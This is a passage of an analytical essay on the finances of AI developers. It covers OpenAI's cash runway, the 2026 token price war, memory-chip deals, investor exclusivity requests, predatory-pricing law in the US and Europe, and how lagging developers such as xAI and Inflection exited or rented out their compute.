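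OpenAI is private and does not publish its cash balance. The $122 billion it raised in March and the $11 billion from November, less $45 billion of cash burn, would leave $88 billion, plus whatever it held at the start of the year. This assumes investors have already paid everything they promised. If OpenAI has about $100 billion, how long the money lasts depends mostly on next year's revenue.

| OpenAI's revenue in 2027 | Cash burn in 2027 | Runway from the end of 2026 |
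|---|---|---|
| $105 billion, as forecast | $40 billion | 30 months |
| $70 billion (doubles) | $75 billion | 16 months |
| $35 billion (no growth) | $110 billion | 11 months |

The table assumes that OpenAI raises no more money, cannot reduce its spending and keeps burning cash at the 2027 rate. Even the first row may be optimistic. If the July projection for 2026 to 2030 still holds, OpenAI will burn an average of $64 billion a year after 2027 and run out of money in late 2028. The last row applies Amodei's warning to OpenAI's forecast. If the expected growth came a year late, OpenAI would use up $100 billion before the end of 2027.

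OpenAI would try to raise more money, but investors have become harder to persuade. In September 2026 it set out to raise $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion, but later reduced its target to $20 billion at $1.25 trillion. *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk* (Faisal, 2026) reports a financial adviser's account of "lots of arm twisting" with existing investors. According to *OpenAI Is Hitting Serious Financial Trouble* (Landymore, 2026), investors complained about how fast the company was burning cash and how little they could see of its accounts. They also remembered that OpenAI had told them its annualised revenue was $50 billion, nearly $20 billion less than the figure it had given a month earlier.

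吕 attributes that gap mainly to how the companies count sales made through cloud providers. Anthropic includes the provider's share in its annualised revenue, while OpenAI counts only what it keeps. This makes OpenAI look somewhat smaller next to Anthropic than it is.

So far, investors' resistance is partly about price. If they valued OpenAI at half of $1.25 trillion, it could still cover next year's expected burn by selling about 6% of the company. Existing shareholders would be disappointed, but OpenAI would not be close to insolvency. The danger is that disappointing revenue would both increase the amount OpenAI needs and lower what investors will pay. If it had to raise $110 billion at a valuation of $400 billion, it would have to sell more than a fifth of itself, assuming it could find buyers.

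Borrowing is an expensive alternative even for a stronger company. 吕 reports that funds connected with the investment firm Blackstone planned to provide $9 billion of debt for a deal to buy chips for Anthropic, at a yield of more than 10%. Interest would be at least $900 million a year, and the $9 billion would cover less than two months of Anthropic's compute commitments for the coming year.

### When chip rents fall

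Amodei's example ignores that a developer with too much compute can rent some of it out, as SpaceX did. In the example, the developer that expected $150 billion in revenue and took in $80 billion has $23 billion more research compute than it planned to use. If it can rent out the excess for what it pays, it turns its $20 billion loss into a profit of about $3 billion. If rents have fallen 40% below its contract price, it still loses $6 billion, and if they have fallen 70%, it loses $13 billion.

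The developer will probably need to rent out its compute when rents are low. If customers everywhere buy less AI than expected, many developers will have spare chips at once, as the DRAM makers all had spare memory.

Lower rents also help competitors that waited. Suppose a rival buys the same compute for $60 billion a year, while the early buyer pays $100 billion. If each has revenue of $150 billion, the rival makes a profit of $90 billion and the early buyer makes $50 billion. The rival can also cut its prices further without losing money. The early buyer has an advantage only if having the compute sooner won it customers or a better model that is still worth something when the rival arrives.

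Rents for AI chips showed signs of falling at the end of November 2026. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden surplus of servers with Nvidia's chips, the standard hardware for AI. But in the week to 28 November, the rental price of Nvidia's B300 chip fell 5.7% to $10.85 an hour, while that of the cheaper B200 rose 4.7% to $9.52, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). One week of mixed prices is not enough evidence to show a glut.

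Rents would also have to fall a long way before the fall hurt a developer with long contracts. Short-term compute was still much more expensive than long-term compute in the third quarter. If short-term compute cost twice as much, rents could halve before long-term buyers were paying more than the market price. Until then, a fall would help Anthropic, which could replace some of its expensive short-term compute at lower prices. A further fall would hurt Anthropic far more than the initial fall helped, because its multi-year commitments are much larger than its short-term ones.

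### If progress slowed

Some people expect OpenAI to fail if AI progress slows. Their reasoning draws largely on Patel's argument that a developer's margin depends on how much better its model is than the alternatives. If the best models stopped improving, cheaper ones would catch up and OpenAI would have to cut its prices. Its revenue would then fall short of the $105 billion it expects in 2027, but it would still have to pay for the compute it had already ordered. Investors who had paid for rapid growth would have little reason to cover the shortfall.

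Xie Siyuan, a managing director at a Chinese investment firm, argues nearly the opposite. He told 吕 in an interview that if developers everywhere stopped spending on larger models and commercial expansion, the leading companies would soon show profits, because they could keep selling what they had without paying for research. Amodei also doubts that competition would remove all the profit, because few companies can afford to enter the market and their models have different strengths.

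Amodei's $100 billion example shows how both predictions could be right. A developer that stops training but keeps its $150 billion revenue makes $100 billion if it can get out of its contracts for training compute, and $50 billion if it can't. If competition then halves its revenue to $75 billion, it makes $25 billion in the first case and loses $25 billion in the second. A slowdown would therefore be most dangerous for a developer with falling revenue and contracts it can't leave.

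OpenAI would enter a slowdown in a weaker position than the hypothetical developer, because it already loses more than a dollar for every dollar of sales. With a year or two of warning, it could order less compute and let its existing contracts expire. But if progress stalled in 2027, OpenAI would already have ordered most of that year's compute, and it would need more from investors than the $40 billion it now plans to burn.

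## Cutting prices, buying up chips and closing off investors

A company that wanted to push a rival towards running out of cash could undercut its prices, buy up the chips and power it needs, or persuade investors not to fund it. AI developers have done things that look like all three, though each time they also had an ordinary business reason.

### The price war of 2026

Developers charge software companies by the token, and charge more for the text a model writes (output) than for the text it reads (input). According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Weighs Significant Price Cuts in Rivalry With Anthropic* (2026), OpenAI was considering large price cuts in June 2026 because it expected Anthropic to make similar ones, but had not yet decided. A Wall Street Journal report, summarised by 许 in *补贴→Token计费→降价！OpenAI打响价格战，Token经济学拐点将至？*, added that OpenAI hoped to win business customers from Anthropic.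 Those customers were starting to worry about their bills, and Uber had used up its annual token budget in four months.

Anthropic moved first, launching its mid-range model Sonnet 5 on 30 June at what it called a temporary price of $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. Big Technology's *AI Model Prices Are Falling At The Worst Moment* recounts how Meta, SpaceX and Moonshot then all released cheap models within eight days in July. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 matched Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on some benchmarks at a fraction of the price, and SpaceX's Grok 4.5 cost less than half as much as Opus 4.8. Moonshot planned to release its Kimi K3 as an open-weight model, though its size makes it expensive to run.

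On 30 July OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, its smallest current model, by 80%. Luna had been out for only three weeks, and Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) noted that such cuts usually come months after a launch. Anthropic made the Sonnet 5 price permanent in August. On 22 September the two companies released cheaper models within hours of each other. The prices in the table come from Woolf's *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%* (2026).

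| Price per million tokens, summer → end of September 2026 | Input | Output | Repeated input |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Luna (small) | $1 → $0.10 | $6 → $0.50 | $0.10 → $0.01 |
| OpenAI's Sol (large) | $5 → $2 | $30 → $10 | $0.50 → $0.10 |
| Anthropic's Opus (large) | $5 → $4 | $25 → $20 | $0.50 → $0.20 |
| Anthropic's Fable (largest) | $10, no change | $50, no change | $1 → $0.25 |

The last column matters most for coding agents, which resend the whole conversation to the model at every step. Woolf estimates that the Fable cut alone made agents 70% to 75% cheaper to run. That holds only if repeated input makes up nearly the whole bill. If 97% of the tokens were repeated input, 2% new input and 1% output, the saving would be about 44%.

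Vercel is a company that routes requests to many developers' models. By October, its customers were paying 57% less per token than in April, but their total spending had risen. Hindustan Times' *The AI Price War Is Heating Up* (2026) reported that OpenAI was gaining ground on Anthropic. In November, Anthropic was selling a newer model, Sonnet 5.5, at $2 and $10, prices that had originally been temporary.

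### China's earlier price war

Chinese developers had been through this two years earlier. In May 2024 DeepSeek released a model at 1 yuan, about 14 cents, per million tokens of input. ByteDance responded with a price 99.3% below what it called the industry's usual level, Alibaba cut one model's price by 97%, and Baidu made two models free. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in an interview that summer that its price was slightly above cost, and that he had not expected the large companies to follow because their much higher costs meant they would lose money.

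If Liang was right, the company that started the price war could charge less because its costs were lower, while the richer companies that cut their prices in response were subsidising them from other income. Someone looking only at the prices could not have told which companies were subsidising them.

Chinese prices also put pressure on the American developers. According to Woolf, a chart that OpenAI published with the July cut shows that, at its old price, Luna would have compared badly with DeepSeek's V4 Pro. The technology news site The Decoder also wrote that low-cost Chinese providers had probably contributed to the cut, and noted that Microsoft was promoting its own models as cheaper alternatives to OpenAI's.

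### Did costs fall as far as prices?

A price cut takes customers from a rival whether or not the seller can afford it. A seller whose costs have fallen can keep the price down indefinitely, but one that loses money on every sale has to stop eventually. *What AI slowdown?* (Nolan, 2026) reports that both companies said they were passing on savings with their September releases. *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models* (Franzen, 2026) reports that OpenAI attributed its savings to better inference and caching (storing text the model has already processed).

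The Chinese commentator 研外之意 doubted this in July, in *OpenAI 的大模型价格战，历史早已写过结局*. Amazon's cloud business cut its prices more than a hundred times between 2006 and 2018 and was profitable each time. But OpenAI lost about $1.60 for every dollar of revenue in the first quarter of 2026, so the commentator suspected that investors were paying for its price cuts. However, an operating loss includes the cost of training, so OpenAI could make a profit on every token and still lose money overall.

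Whether OpenAI sells below cost depends on which costs count.

| What counts as a cost | OpenAI's cost per $1 of revenue, 2025 |
|---|---|
| Compute for paying users (October) | $0.30 |
| "Cost of revenue" in its accounts | $0.58 |
| Costs in its adjusted gross margin | $0.67 |
| All spending, including training | $2.62 |

The first figure comes from a report relayed by Fortune (2025), the second from accounts described by TechSpot, and the third from The Decoder. Part of the gap probably comes from free users, who cost money to serve. Companies also have some choice about where to record these costs. The Information reported that some start-ups record part of their inference costs as marketing, which improves their gross margin without changing their losses. Cursor, a coding tool built largely on other companies' models, had a gross margin of minus 23% in one recent quarter, so it was selling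 below its running costs.

OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) reports that the company's Sol model rewrote some of the software that runs OpenAI's models, which cut the cost of serving Sol by 20%. Other experiments made token generation more than 15% more efficient. If both gains applied fully to Luna, its running cost would fall by about 30%, far less than the 80% cut in its price.

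Luna could still cover its running cost if its margin was high enough before the price cut. If it cost 30 cents to serve each dollar of sales, the figure reported for paying users in 2025, the savings would lower that to 21 cents. The same work would now sell for 20 cents, so OpenAI would lose 1 cent. If the cost before the cut was 20 cents, OpenAI would still make 6 cents on each 20 cents of sales. If it was 40 cents, OpenAI would lose 8 cents.

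Other evidence suggests that Luna's costs were low. 研外之意 cites a report that OpenAI had halved its inference costs with a method it kept secret even from most of its own staff. DeepSeek had been selling a small model, V4 Flash, at $0.14 for input and $0.28 for output since April, so a cheap model can evidently cost very little to run. OpenAI halved Luna's price again in September, when it replaced the model with a better one. Luna probably covered its running cost, but nobody outside OpenAI has the figures to confirm it.

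Companies are more likely to sell below cost through monthly subscriptions, because a heavy user pays no more than a light one. 许 reports that Microsoft lost an average of more than $20 a month on each user of its coding assistant, GitHub Copilot, and as much as $80 on some heavy users. Microsoft began charging by the token in June 2026.

### Who loses more from a price cut

McGee argued that the larger seller loses most in a price war. In the market for tokens, that seller is probably Anthropic. It earned 79% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 from usage charges, according to *Anthropic*, a profile by the private-company research firm Sacra. OpenAI gets more than 60% of its revenue from consumer subscriptions, according to 研外之意, and the July cut did not change their monthly prices. If both companies cut token prices by 10% and sold as many tokens as before, Anthropic would lose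 nearly 8% of its revenue and OpenAI at most 4%. Google and Meta would lose an even smaller share.

Anthropic estimated that price cuts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026. That is only 3.4% of the revenue it would otherwise have had, and its revenue still grew by 47%. But $600 million is slightly more than Anthropic's operating loss for the quarter. Opus 5.5 went on sale at its lower price only about a week before the quarter ended, so the full effect of that price will appear later.

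研外之意 argued in July that Anthropic could ignore the price war because its business customers cared more about reliability and safety. The test would be whether Anthropic let the price of Sonnet 5 rise on 31 August as planned. It kept the lower price, so it evidently thought that customers did care about price.

A model with a lower price can cost a business more overall if staff have to spend time on its failures. PitchBook estimated that, including this staff time, a typical business task cost about $2.56 with Opus 4.8 and about $5.83 with the cheapest model it compared. A developer with a better model can therefore keep some customers without matching a rival's price.

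There is little sign that either company wanted to bankrupt the other. Altman said OpenAI wanted to offer the best combination of price and intelligence at every level, according to 江 (2026), in *OpenAI突然宣布：GPT-5.6大幅降价，2折起售*. He had also written that Sol already cost half as much as Anthropic's Fable 5 and that he would happily sell it for a quarter as much. These remarks suggest he was trying to win customers. PitchBook comes closer to alleging an attack on rivals. It thinks Meta, which can rely on advertising revenue, charges roughly what Muse Spark costs it, or even less, to turn AI models into a cheap commodity. That is an analyst's inference, and Meta might equally be charging little because it entered the market late and needs customers.

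Even without such a motive, the price war could frighten investors. Ara Kharazian, lead economist at the payments company Ramp, told Nolan that the price war was making it harder for both companies to profit from AI. OpenAI is more vulnerable to investors' fears than Anthropic because it has not yet sold shares to the public.

### Buying memory before rivals can

A developer can also hurt its rivals by making their supplies more expensive. Economists call this raising rivals' costs, after a 1983 article by Steven Salop and David Scheffman. It works best when suppliers cannot quickly produce more, as with advanced chips and memory, whose factories take years to build. Developers can also make electricity scarce by reserving grid connections they may not use.

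Suppose two developers each need memory that costs $20 billion at today's price. One signs a contract to buy $30 billion of it at that price, and the resulting shortage raises the market price by half. Its rival now has to pay $30 billion for the memory it needs, while the hoarder's extra $10 billion of memory is worth $15 billion, a paper profit of $5 billion. If the market price had halved instead, the extra memory would be worth only $5 billion, and the rival would have paid $10 billion for its own supply. Hoarding is therefore also a bet on prices, and a developer that loses the bet pays more for the memory it needs than its rival does.

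On 1 October 2025 OpenAI announced letters of intent for Samsung and SK Hynix, the two largest makers of DRAM memory chips, to supply Stargate, its data-centre programme. The target was 900,000 wafers a month, about 40% of the world's DRAM capacity by estimates at the time. A wafer is a disc of silicon that yields hundreds of chips. Shop prices for computer memory more than doubled by December, and Micron said it would stop selling memory to consumers.

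The hardware channel Moore's Law Is Dead argued that OpenAI wanted to keep the memory from competitors. It also argued that OpenAI had negotiated both deals at once so that neither supplier would realise how scarce memory was about to become. The size of the target gives this some support. By a rough calculation, that many wafers would supply memory for about 30 million AI chips a year, which would draw about 50 gigawatts. By the end of that October, OpenAI had announced deals with Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom for 26 gigawatts over several years. Some of the wafers would have gone into ordinary server memory, but the target was still far more than OpenAI could have used soon.

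The deal also has a good innocent explanation. A letter of intent usually does not oblige the buyer to take anything, and the announced plan included Samsung and SK increasing production, so the target may have been a distant goal rather than an order for existing supply. Memory makers also have reason to want such a promise before they build, since Qimonda and Elpida went bankrupt after the industry built too much. If an order persuades Samsung to build another factory, memory eventually becomes cheaper for everyone, including OpenAI's rivals.

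OpenAI would also have had reason to secure memory early even without competitors. In 2025 demand exceeded its forecasts, and it had to buy more expensive compute at short notice, The Decoder reported. Its adjusted gross margin was 33%, well short of its 46% target.

The letters also didn't cause the whole price rise. DRAM was already getting more expensive that summer, because the makers had moved production to the stacked memory used in AI chips and all the large cloud companies were ordering it. The announcement probably made other buyers hurry to place orders, which would have raised prices even if OpenAI never took any wafers. The only evidence that OpenAI meant to harm rivals is the timing and size of the deals.

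### Asking investors to stay away from rivals

Reuters reported in October 2024 that OpenAI, while raising $6.6 billion, had asked investors not to back five other companies. Three were AI developers: Anthropic, Elon Musk's xAI and Safe Superintelligence, founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. The other two, Perplexity and Glean, sold AI search tools.

Such a request could hurt a rival that needs very large sums, because few investors can provide them. Suppose a developer needs $10 billion. If several investors compete to fund it at a valuation of $100 billion, it sells 10% of itself. If most of them have promised to stay away and the rest value it at only $50 billion, it has to sell 20%, if it can raise the money at all.

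An investor that agrees not to invest in a company's promising rival will want something in return, such as paying less for the company's own shares. If the rival then raises the money elsewhere, the company will have made that concession without depriving the rival of funding.

Musk challenged the request in court in November 2024, adding antitrust claims to his existing lawsuit against OpenAI and accusing it of organising a boycott of its competitors. His lawyers said that at least one large investor in OpenAI's round had later declined to invest in xAI. They asked for an order stopping OpenAI from discouraging investment in its rivals while the case continued.

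Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to issue the order in March 2025 because Musk had not met the high standard for one. Her decision did not settle whether OpenAI had broken antitrust law, and the court put those claims aside to hear Musk's complaints about OpenAI's non-profit origins first. Altman later said under oath that OpenAI had not generally barred investors from backing rivals. He said it had told investors with continuing access to its confidential information that they would lose that access if they made anything more than a passive investment in a competitor, and he called this standard practice in the industry.

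The restriction Altman describes is narrower and has an obvious purpose, since an investor on one developer's board could pass that company's plans to a rival. It would still discourage investors who wanted to see OpenAI's plans from backing its rivals, and those investors may have been the best informed.

Whatever OpenAI asked for, its rivals kept raising money. xAI raised $6 billion in December 2024, while the judge was still considering Musk's request. MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment firm, and Altimeter both invested in OpenAI's 2024 round. MGX then helped lead a $30 billion round for Anthropic in February 2026, and Altimeter helped lead another of $65 billion in May, according to Sacra. Large technology companies also spread their investments. Barnett (2026) argues in *A “Minority Report” on Antitrust Policy in the Generative AI Ecosystem* that their partnerships with developers are usually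 not exclusive, which makes it harder for any one company to shut out the rest.

Exclusivity might work better when money is short. In 2026 an investor that turned Anthropic down could expect another to take its place. If only a few investors were still willing to fund developers, a promise by two or three of them not to fund a rival could decide whether it survived.

### American and European law on selling below cost

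American law makes it hard to win a case about low prices. In *Brooke Group v. Brown & Williamson* (1993), the Supreme Court required a company complaining of predatory pricing to prove both that its rival's prices were below an appropriate measure of the rival's costs and that the rival was likely enough to earn back its losses later.

The case was about cheap unbranded cigarettes. Liggett, a small manufacturer owned by Brooke Group, introduced them, and Brown & Williamson responded with its own version and large rebates to wholesalers. The Court accepted that a jury could find that Brown & Williamson had sold below cost for 18 months and had meant to harm Liggett. Liggett still lost, because Brown & Williamson had only about 12% of the cigarette market and could recover its losses only if the other large manufacturers also raised their prices. The Court saw too little reason to expect that.

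An AI developer would struggle to recover its losses for much the same reason. Suppose OpenAI lost $1 billion a year on Luna for two years and drove out a rival. If it could then charge up to 10% above the competitive price before customers switched to another model, it would need sales worth at least $20 billion at competitive prices to recover the $2 billion. Google, Meta and Anthropic would be competing for the same customers during that time. An open-weight model would still be available even if the company that trained it had gone bankrupt.

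Luna's price cut would therefore probably pass the American test even if it was below cost, which it may well not have been. The Supreme Court did not say which costs to use, but American courts often use average variable cost, which covers only costs that rise with output. For a developer, that includes inference but not training. A developer that has committed to pay for chips even if they sit idle spends almost nothing extra by using them, so its lawyers could argue that its variable cost was close to zero. A rival could answer that the developer should count the rent it could have earned by leasing out the chips.

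European law is stricter, but it applies only to a company that already dominates its market. AKZO, a Dutch chemical company, had threatened to ruin a small British competitor unless it left part of the market. The European Court of Justice ruled on the case in 1991, holding that courts can presume abuse when a dominant company charges less than its average variable cost. A price above average variable cost but below average total cost is an abuse if it is part of a plan to eliminate a competitor. Later judgments confirmed that nobody has to prove the company could earn its losses back.

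OpenAI's revenue in 2025 covered its running costs but not its total spending. In that range, OpenAI's plans would matter under European law, while American courts would seldom intervene. But OpenAI almost certainly does not dominate the market for tokens, because Anthropic is so strong there. The European rule might matter more for ChatGPT, which had more than a billion weekly users in August 2026. Most pay nothing, though OpenAI spends money to serve them. OpenAI could reply that free users see advertisements or later subscribe, and that Google's Gemini app also has more than a billion users, though that count is monthly.

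### Applying the law to the memory deals

The Supreme Court extended the *Brooke Group* test to buying in *Weyerhaeuser v. Ross-Simmons* (2007). Weyerhaeuser, a large timber company, bought about 65% of the alder logs in the Pacific Northwest. Ross-Simmons, a sawmill that had closed, accused it of paying too much for logs and buying more than it needed, so that competitors could not afford them. A jury found damages of $26 million, which antitrust law tripled to about $79 million, but the Supreme Court unanimously set the judgment aside. A company making such a claim must show that its rival's bidding pushed the rival's own costs above its revenue from the finished product, and that the rival was likely to recover those losses.

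On the main theory in that case, the buyer recovers its losses by paying less for logs once the other buyers have gone. That would not work for OpenAI, because makers of phones, computers and AI chips would still be buying memory even if every rival developer disappeared. The Court also recognised that a buyer might recover its losses by raising the price of its own product, if the same companies compete with it for both supplies and customers. AI developers do compete for both, but the surviving developers and open-weight models would again make it hard to raise prices.

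A case against the memory deals would also have to show that the memory made OpenAI's products cost more than they earned. OpenAI loses money overall, but memory is only one of its costs, and if it had locked in a low price before the shortage, the deals would have made its products cheaper to supply. The deals were letters of intent, not purchases, and the case would be stronger if OpenAI had bought the wafers and left them in a warehouse, or if its contracts had forbidden Samsung to supply other developers. Courts would judge such a ban mainly by how much of the market it closed to competitors, and much less by the price of memory.

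### Investors who sell before the bill arrives

In *Venture Predation* (2023), the law professors Matthew Wansley and Samuel Weinstein argue that courts are wrong to look for recoupment only in a company's own profits. A start-up may never earn back what it lost by selling below cost, but its founders and early investors can still profit by selling their shares while later investors still believe, because of its rapid growth, that it will dominate the market.

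Uber is one of Wansley and Weinstein's main examples. It made its first annual operating profit in 2023, fourteen years after its founding, but its co-founder Travis Kalanick had already sold his shares for more than $2.5 billion in 2019. They think courts should treat such a sale as a form of recoupment, which would make it easier to sue a start-up that uses investors' money to drive out competitors.

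High valuations make this strategy tempting. In the autumn of 2026 investors valued OpenAI at $1.25 trillion, which was 25 times its annualised revenue of $50 billion. Suppose a developer gains $1 billion of annual revenue by selling at a loss of $500 million a year. If investors keep valuing the company at 25 times revenue, its valuation rises by $25 billion. An early investor with 4% of the shares gains $1 billion on paper, while its share of the annual loss is $20 million.

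OpenAI and Anthropic both had this incentive, since they were cutting prices as they prepared to sell shares to the public. A developer that expected to make money honestly from a fast-growing market would have acted similarly, though. Wansley and Weinstein's theory also requires later investors to believe in the growth without looking too closely at what it cost. But OpenAI's investors were already complaining about its cash burn, and Anthropic had to publish an estimate of what its price cuts had cost. The theory fits a company better when investors can't tell from its accounts how much it loses on each sale, which can happen if it books inference costs as marketing.

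### Better models

Rivals' spending on newer models is the spending most likely to hurt a developer and the hardest to challenge in court. On OpenRouter, rivals' newer models take most of the revenue share that a frontier model loses, and they can do so without being sold below cost.

Suppose a developer spends $20 billion training a new model and sells it at a 60% gross margin. Each dollar of sales costs 40 cents to serve, so the price is far above variable cost. Training doesn't count as a variable cost because the developer paid for it before the first sale. An American court would not condemn the price as below cost, even if the developer knew that its rival could not afford to keep up.

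The European rule on total cost could take training into account, but only by guessing how much the model will sell. Suppose a model costs $20 billion to develop. If it brings in $30 billion over its life and costs $12 billion to run, it loses $2 billion. If it brings in $35 billion and costs $14 billion to run, it makes $1 billion. The same price could be above or below cost depending on whether a competitor releases a better model a few months earlier than expected.

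Customers also benefit from the new model immediately, whether or not the rival survives. In *Allied Orthopedic v. Tyco* (2010), a federal appeals court ruled that a genuine product improvement does not by itself break the law against monopolies, however much it hurts competitors. The court refused to weigh the benefit against the harm because it did not think judges could do so reliably. A poorer developer suing a richer one would need evidence of other anticompetitive conduct, such as a contract that stopped customers or suppliers from dealing with it.

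## What happens to developers that fall behind, and how many can survive

A developer that can't afford to build models as good as its rivals' rarely goes bankrupt. Most that dropped out after 2023 lost their best staff to a larger company or moved into a cheaper business. Elon Musk's xAI instead merged with a company that could cover its costs.

### The developers that dropped out

Inflection raised about $1.5 billion, much of it to build a chatbot called Pi. In March 2024 Microsoft hired Mustafa Suleyman, an Inflection co-founder who had earlier co-founded DeepMind, along with most of the company's roughly 70 staff. Microsoft reportedly paid Inflection about $650 million, mainly for the right to use its models. Inflection's investors reportedly got back slightly more than they had put in. What was left of the company began selling chatbots to businesses.

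Amazon made a similar deal in June 2024 with Adept, which trained models to operate software. Amazon hired Adept's chief executive and much of its team, and licensed its technology. Adept said its original plan would have forced it to focus too much on raising money for models.

In August Google paid a reported $2.7 billion to license Character.AI's technology and rehire its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, who had left Google three years earlier. Shazeer became one of the technical leaders of Gemini. Character.AI kept its app, in which people chat with invented characters, but stopped training large models and built on open-weight ones instead.

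Stability AI, which makes the image generator Stable Diffusion, came closest to insolvency. In the first quarter of 2024 it reportedly lost more than $30 million on revenue of less than $5 million. New investors put in about $80 million that June, and its suppliers reportedly forgave about $100 million of debt and $300 million of future payments. In September 2024 the German developer Aleph Alpha shifted its focus from language models to software that helps governments and firms use AI. Its founder, Jonas Andrulis, said that having a European language model was no longer enough of a business.

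| Developer | Year | What happened | Business afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection | 2024 | Microsoft hired most of the staff | Chatbots for businesses |
| Adept | 2024 | Amazon hired much of the team | Software agents |
| Character.AI | 2024 | Google hired the founders | Chat app on open-weight models |
| Stability AI | 2024 | New investors and creditors rescued it | Image, video and audio tools |
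| Aleph Alpha | 2024 | Changed business | Software for governments and firms |
| 01.AI (China) | 2025 | Stopped training its largest models; staff moved to Alibaba | Products built on other companies' models |
| Baichuan (China) | 2025 | Changed business | Medical AI |
| xAI | 2026 | Merged with SpaceX | Still trains Grok, and rents out compute |

Rivals' spending contributed to several of these exits by making it too expensive for these companies to build a competitive model. Stability's costs were so far above its revenue that it would probably have needed a rescue anyway.

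The exits reduced competition by less than their number suggests, because Microsoft, Amazon and Google each gained a team of experienced researchers. A company that had spent heavily to drive out Character.AI would still have had to compete with its founders, who went to work on Google's Gemini. Inflection's investors recovered their money, so they had less reason to refuse to fund the next new developer.

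### How SpaceX became its rivals' landlord

According to Alderson's *xAI is looking more like a datacentre REIT than a frontier lab* (2026), Musk's AI company xAI merged with SpaceX in February 2026. SpaceX's money did not solve xAI's technical problems. According to Huxiu's *SpaceX与Anthropic和谷歌签署超700亿美元算力租赁协议，年化收入达260亿美元* (2026), eight of xAI's co-founders had left. By mid-May, fewer than five people worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model, down from more than 20 a year earlier. Someone had also deleted important training data by mistake.

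xAI had filled its first large data centre, Colossus 1 in Memphis, with several different types of chip, and it struggled to train Grok across the mixture. It moved the work to a second site, Colossus 2, which left much of the first one idle.

Meanwhile, Anthropic had more customers than it could serve. Alderson writes that it had begun counting use during busy hours more heavily against subscribers' limits. In May, Anthropic agreed to rent the idle chips, and Google followed in June.

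| | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly payment when signed | $1.25 billion | $920 million |
| Period at the full rate | To May 2029 | October 2026 to June 2029 |
| Chips | More than 220,000, plus part of Colossus 2 | About 110,000 |
| Total if it runs to the end | Nearly $45 billion | About $30 billion |

Willison (2026) quotes the terms of Anthropic's contract from SpaceX's prospectus, and Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) gives the total. Tech Times' *Google Will Pay SpaceX $920 Million A Month For Nvidia GPU Capacity* (2026) gives Google's terms. *Google signs $920M monthly compute deal with SpaceX* (Morales, 2026) reports that the projected rent for a year exceeds everything SpaceX earned in 2025 from Starlink, launches and AI combined.

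Google's payment works out at about $11.50 per chip per hour, roughly four times the usual long-term price but only slightly more than the $10.85 an hour for Nvidia's B300 chip in late November 2026. Google was paying the going rate for compute it could get quickly and cancel early. From 2027 it can leave on 90 days' notice (Kowalski, 2026, *Musk Says Google Wants More SpaceX Compute*). For Anthropic, *The Warring States Period* calculates a price of $50 billion a year per gigawatt. The real price was lower, because the calculation counts only the chips in Colossus 1 and the contract also covers some in Colossus 2.

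The rent quickly improved SpaceX's accounts. Fortune (2026) reported that its AI division's operating loss fell from $2.47 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $1.26 billion in the second. In the third quarter the division brought in $7.56 billion, 52% of the company's revenue, according to New York Times reporting relayed in *Musk Admits SpaceX Is Falling Behind in AI* (Faisal, 2026). An estimated $5 billion of that came from Anthropic. Anthropic's accounts show the same figure for all its spending on short-term compute that quarter, so nearly all of that spending probably went to SpaceX.

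SpaceX also returned to the competition in July, at least for a while, with Grok 4.5. It had trained the model partly on data from the coding tool Cursor, and in August it completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor. But according to The Information's *Inside Musk's First Address to Cursor*, Musk told Cursor's staff that SpaceX's AI unit had fallen behind and that he wasn't used to losing. The same month he briefly renamed an internal group chat "Sell compute because we can't compete".

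By November SpaceX was cutting back, having shut its AI companions project and disbanded the 60-person team behind its image and video generator. According to Faisal, Musk told staff that what each chip earned mattered more than benchmark scores, and that companies that couldn't cover the cost of their chips might go bankrupt or end up renting them out. Anthropic's payments were due to reach about $3.1 billion a month in December.

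High rents help a lagging developer survive, but they also make it expensive to keep competing. At Google's price, using 100,000 chips to train Grok for three months means giving up about $2.5 billion in rent, compared with about $600 million at a quarter of that price. A shortage of compute therefore encourages weaker developers to rent out their chips instead of training models, while a glut would make it cheaper for them to resume training.

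The rent also doesn't cover what SpaceX is building. It spent $16.4 billion on AI infrastructure in the third quarter, more than twice the AI division's revenue, and its tenants can give notice from early 2027. Musk has said Anthropic will probably want another 10 gigawatts. If it doesn't, SpaceX will have to find other tenants or pay for the data centres from its other income.

Anthropic and Google are paying a competitor that could use the money to train better models. They evidently thought turning customers away would be worse. SpaceX also rents chips to a smaller developer, Reflection AI, according to ICT Business' *€24 Billion Awarded to 614 Projects Supporting Critical Tech in Europe*. SpaceX's retreat therefore gave Reflection AI the chips it needed to enter the market.

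### Suppliers that pay their customers' bills

Like Stability's creditors, other suppliers have helped developers cover their costs. Chip, memory and cloud companies have invested billions in the developers that buy from them. Anthropic listed the memory makers Micron, Samsung and SK Hynix among the backers of its May 2026 funding round, and $15 billion of the money came from large cloud companies. Axios' *Big-name AI founders could hit a wall* reported that Microsoft and Nvidia had already promised Anthropic a combined $15 billion in November 2025.

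Amazon's deal with Anthropic shows why a supplier might do this. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* reports that Anthropic promised in April 2026 to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's cloud over ten years. Amazon invested $5 billion and offered up to $20 billion more if Anthropic met commercial targets, on top of the $8 billion it had already put in. If Anthropic survives long enough to pay, and Amazon keeps 30 cents of each dollar of cloud sales as profit, the contract will earn Amazon about $30 billion. That is nearly as much as the $33 billion it may invest, and it will still own the shares.

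Such an investor would lose a lot by driving the developer out of business. Suppose a cloud company owns 10% of a rival worth $500 billion and sells it $20 billion of compute a year at a 30% profit margin. If the rival failed, the cloud company would lose shares worth $50 billion, plus $6 billion a year in profit until it found other customers for the compute. To come out ahead, it would have to gain more than that from the rival's former users. Google owns part of Anthropic and sells it compute, but still uses Gemini to compete for Anthropic's customers.

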